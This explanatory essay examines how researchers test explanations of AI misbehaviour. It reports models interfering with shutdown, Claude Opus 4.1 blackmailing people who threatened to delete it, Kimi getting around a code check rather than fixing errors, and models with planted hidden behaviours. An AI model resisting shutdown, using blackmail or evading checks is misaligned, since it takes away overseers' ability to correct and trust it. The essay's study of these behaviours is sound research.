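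Developers know what score they trained a network to improve, whereas biologists usually have to work out what selection favoured. But knowing the score does not reveal the network's goal. Smith and colleagues compare the score with inclusive fitness, a measure of how successfully an animal passes on its genes through its own offspring and by helping relatives. Selection tends to increase inclusive fitness, but animals do not think about it; they feel hunger and fear, which usually led their ancestors to do things that increased it. The agent in CoinRun likewise learned a habit that earned the reward in training and failed when the coin was placed elsewhere.

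Researchers can record a network's training, repeat it from different starting points and change one thing to see the effect, which is the best reason to hope for better explanations of networks. Biologists can do something similar with bacteria, but they cannot rerun the evolution of bats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's abilities and internal structure emerge during training.

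Lack of access is a serious obstacle to this work. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that let outsiders look inside a model rarely share copies saved during training. Access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Researchers therefore often have to explain a network using only its finished form, much as a biologist without fossils would have to explain a species using only its living members.

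## Testing explanations of why an AI model misbehaves

Researchers who have only a finished model can still change its situation and see whether its behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Such tests also help developers choose a remedy, since the right one depends on the cause.

### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown while working on mathematics problems. One explanation was that the models had a survival drive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examines a simpler one, that the models had two conflicting instructions and could not tell which took priority.

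The researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to work through a series of problems and submit its answers at the end. Partway through, they told it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, so complying meant leaving the task unfinished. They ran each version about 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until it was imminent | 7% |
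| In advance, that a shutdown might come and it should comply | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that the shutdown would wipe the model and make way for a newer one | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in about 500 runs each. The researchers counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including an attempt by Gemini to hand in its answers first, so its 7 per cent compliance rate does not mean that it resisted the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs.

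The perfect compliance in the third and fourth rows is weaker evidence against a survival drive than it looks, because a model with a weak drive might still obey a very clear order. The last row is more informative because the researchers had not clarified the instructions there, so a survival drive strong enough to explain the 7 per cent should have appeared again. It did not, which suggests that the unfinished task was responsible. This control could have supported either explanation, and so could the control that the bluebird study lacked.

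The setting was also obviously artificial. In 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought this environment was too confusing to measure one.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), the journal version of Palisade's study, covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not always eliminate it, and Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording worked less well on Gemini than its own. But the two groups largely agree about the cause. The Palisade researchers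 attribute the resistance mainly to something like a drive to finish tasks, and say they never claimed that it came from a general motive to survive.

A drive to finish tasks may itself be worrying. One critic of the Google DeepMind post pointed out that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system could resist shutdown without valuing survival. Developers can tell a model in one prompt not to resist shutdown, but they cannot list every harmful action that might help it finish its work. The critic also expected the problem to grow as companies train models on longer tasks.

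Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers, replied that a model may protect the task it has just received without having learned to preserve itself in general. He thought protecting the task was enough to explain the results. The critic saw no real difference, since a model that reasons more will identify more situations in which staying on is useful. The experiment can't settle this, because it tested only three models from 2025 on one short task.

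### Finding a motive and testing it

*Model Incrimination* (2026) describes a two-step method for investigating such behaviour. Researchers first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to list possible motives. This reasoning can misrepresent what drives the model, so they treat it only as a source of hypotheses. They then change the instructions or the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour differently depending on the motive. Since nobody knows the true motive, they rely on agreement between independent experiments.

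In one of their six test environments, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to install an automatic check for a certain kind of coding error and then save a small file. The existing code was full of such errors, so the check blocked the file. In 13 per cent of runs Kimi disobeyed its instructions by getting around the check instead of fixing the errors, and in its reasoning it often remarked on how much work fixing them would be. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay about the same research, describes the investigation.

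Kimi took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which we would expect if it was avoiding effort. If it had instead misunderstood the job and thought it should leave the errors alone, we would expect it to sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

Such tests need many runs. If removing errors made no difference and the true rate of shortcuts stayed at 13 per cent, a researcher would have about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 runs and about a 0.1 per cent chance in 50.

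The researchers could not settle whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove of its shortcut. They expected a model that knew this to try to hide the shortcut, so they let Kimi choose between a broad review of its work and a narrow one that would miss it. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrow review after taking a shortcut than after doing the job properly. But it might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or known that it had done wrong and been unwilling to cover it up. The researchers concluded that Kimi did prefer less work, and that they had no substantial evidence of anything worse.

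The essay also lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found innocent explanations. In 86 per cent of runs in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18 per cent when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The instruction evidently had a large effect, but it does not explain the blackmail that continued without it.

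A list of cases chosen because they had innocent explanations can't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. Investigators could also repeat the mistake Gould and Lewontin described, with confusion in place of adaptation. An investigator who tries enough clarifications will probably find one that makes the behaviour stop, and can then say the model was confused. An explanation based on confusion has to make predictions that could fail, just like one based on a hidden goal.

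Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also try to establish whether a model made a mistake or understood that it was defying its operator. They warn that their rates do not rank models fairly, because they were deliberately searching for failures. In one scenario, the model that most often acted covertly also most often remarked that it might be in a test, so they could not rule out that it acted this way because it recognised the test.

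### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when someone edits its prompt. Their automated system, CHIVE, searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, suggests causes, and tests each one by editing the prompt and collecting new answers.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that returns a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, usually giving 9 as the highest number. The program called the inputs "max" and "min", although the first was not a maximum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, which showed that the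 names had caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to evaluate tools that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would substantially change the model's behaviour, first without a tool and then with one of three, including the sparse autoencoders that sometimes give plausible results for random networks. None of the tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, the researchers scored from 0 to 1 how reliably Opus gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that did not. The tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings they tried.

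The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible to Opus in the conversation. Opus needed evidence of whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions included an explicit causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues do not conclude that the tools are useless. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, and more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, might leave clearer signs inside a network. Developers also use the tools to find out what a model believed, for example whether it knew it was concealing something, which is a different question from what an edit would do. The researchers did not let Opus alter activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment, and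 they did not test tools that analyse a network's weights. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until the tools perform better.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that plausible explanations are easy to produce. They took four published cases in which researchers had used an activation-reading tool to discover why a model behaved oddly, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts. The experiments matter because choosing between guesses is harder than producing them.

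Asking a model why it misbehaved is no substitute for an experiment. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the results gave no evidence that either had special access to the causes of its actions.

An edit to a prompt can also suggest the answer. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) reports a test of patience in which 13 models chose between one candy now and three later. All 13 chose to wait, but all switched when told they were under pressure and did not want to wait. The pressure may have made the models impatient, or they may have simply accepted this description of themselves. Mentioning the pressure without telling the models what they wanted would help separate the two explanations.

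### Twelve factors and 23 models

Most of these investigations concern one model in one situation. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, looked for general causes in 628,653 runs of 23 models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They built 11 workplace scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They randomly varied 12 features of the scenarios.

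Six of the features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system that pursues its own goals. They included a conflict between the model's goals and the humans' goals, a threat to replace the model, and human review of its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to avoid misbehaviour.

The researchers estimated the effect of each feature with the formula

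odds of misbehaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where b sets the starting level for a given model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, or a rate of 33 per cent to 50 per cent.

To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much each improved the formula's fit to the data. If S is the improvement from the strategic features alone, N the improvement from the others alone and T the improvement from all 12, the strategic share is

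(S + T − N)/(2T).

This averages the amount the strategic features explain alone and the amount they add once the other features are included. If S were 60, N were 50 and T were 100, the two amounts would be 60 and 50, and the share would be 55 per cent. For most models the actual share was between 30 and 70 per cent, and it did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

The share depends on which features the researchers chose. Adding another influential instruction to the non-strategic group could lower it even if the models stayed the same. Zhang objects to ranking selection against other causes of evolution, and a similar objection applies here, so the results for individual features are more useful than the share.

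Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, had a clear effect on misbehaviour in many combinations of model and scenario, and increased it in 92 per cent of those. But whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not carefully planning for results, although the clues about whether misbehaviour would work were subtle and the models may have missed them.

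Goal conflict can greatly increase measured misbehaviour for a benign reason. In one scenario, recent Claude models almost never misbehaved without a goal conflict. When there was one, they often failed to send an urgent email because they stopped to ask the user for clarification. This counted as misbehaviour, but it may have been a sensible reaction to a tense situation.

The way the researchers designed the scenarios could also have misled them. Their first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so they kept revising until they saw some. Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time whatever the scenario, and a researcher tries 20 versions of a threatening scenario with 20 runs each. There is a 79 per cent chance that at least one version will show a rate of 15 per cent or more. If the researcher picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably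 fall towards 5 per cent, and it will look as though the threat caused the misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by trying out their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. Their scenarios were still designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary from UK AISI, the government institute behind the study, concludes that the results support the view that earlier cases of misbehaviour partly reflected genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious. Conflict might increase misbehaviour because a model pursues its own goals, or because a story about conflict draws the model's attention to the opportunity to misbehave. The study shows that conflict affects misbehaviour, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

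### What kind of claim the evidence supports

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, think many studies describe behaviour and then draw conclusions about intentions. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

- Behavioural evidence shows what a model does, and how often, in a particular setting.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has consequences that matter for safety, such as misleading people.
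- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, by changing a suspected cause and testing other explanations.

A study does not have to work through the levels in order. Palisade's figure of 97 per cent is behavioural evidence. Google DeepMind changed the instructions, which provided causal evidence about the unfinished task but did not show how the network produced the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues cite the Palisade study as an example of missing controls, but they describe it as making a claim about self-preservation, which the Palisade researchers deny.

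Even a behavioural claim can depend on how researchers score the answers. When Gupta and colleagues had AI judges score the same answers under different rules, the proportion counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

They also provide a null model for emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on other subjects. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless examples of unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. If training on harmful examples produced a similar rate, the harmful content might not have caused the misalignment.

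One objection to demanding stronger evidence is that it may delay action until harm has occurred, as happened with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model or reporting an incident. They ask only that people acting on uncertain evidence not describe it as settled.

### Models with a known objective

Researchers can test their methods on models whose objectives they already know. In March 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Asking the models about these behaviours does not reveal them. An investigator has to work out which behaviour each model has, and can then check the answer.

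In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (October 2026), Prasanna, Tay and Westover used 14 of these planted behaviours to study confessions. They trained new models to imitate the ones with hidden behaviours, then questioned the imitators. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an original model that had no planted behaviour for its imitator to confess.

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5 per cent of the control model's answers amounted to a confession at any stage of training. For the other two, forming emotional bonds with users and promoting itself, the figure reached 16.5 per cent. When the model was pressed to name a goal, its answers often contained a made-up one about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. Such answers also appeared before the imitation training began, but less often.

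A single confession can therefore be weak evidence. Models trained to imitate a model with a planted habit of self-promotion confessed to it in up to 97 per cent of answers. Suppose that one model in 100 has this habit, and that the others confess to it 16.5 per cent of the time. A model that confesses when asked once then has only about a 6 per cent chance of having the habit. Asking 20 times would be much more informative, because a model with the habit should confess about 19 times and one without it about three times. But without the control, an investigator would not know whether three confessions were a sign of the habit.

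A model's actions can also be misleading. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a square in a simple maze. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the square every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Someone who saw only those runs might think its goal was to collect keys, although its instructions gave it no reason to pick one up.

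GPT-OSS-20B also made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls, so failing to reach a goal does not show that a system lacks that goal. For this reason, Arghal and colleagues looked inside the network. They found a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. An investigator could use such a map to tell whether a wrong move resulted from an error in the map or from a different goal.

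Planted objectives may be easier to find than those a model acquires in ordinary training. Activation-reading tools that had helped investigators find planted behaviours did not help in the CHIVE experiments. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools worked on planted behaviours because narrow training leaves conspicuous traces, such as a concept that is active inside the network although nothing in the conversation mentions it. In CHIVE's natural cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt. Planted objectives are a real test of a tool, because it can fail to find them, but a tool that succeeds may still miss a goal that nobody planted.
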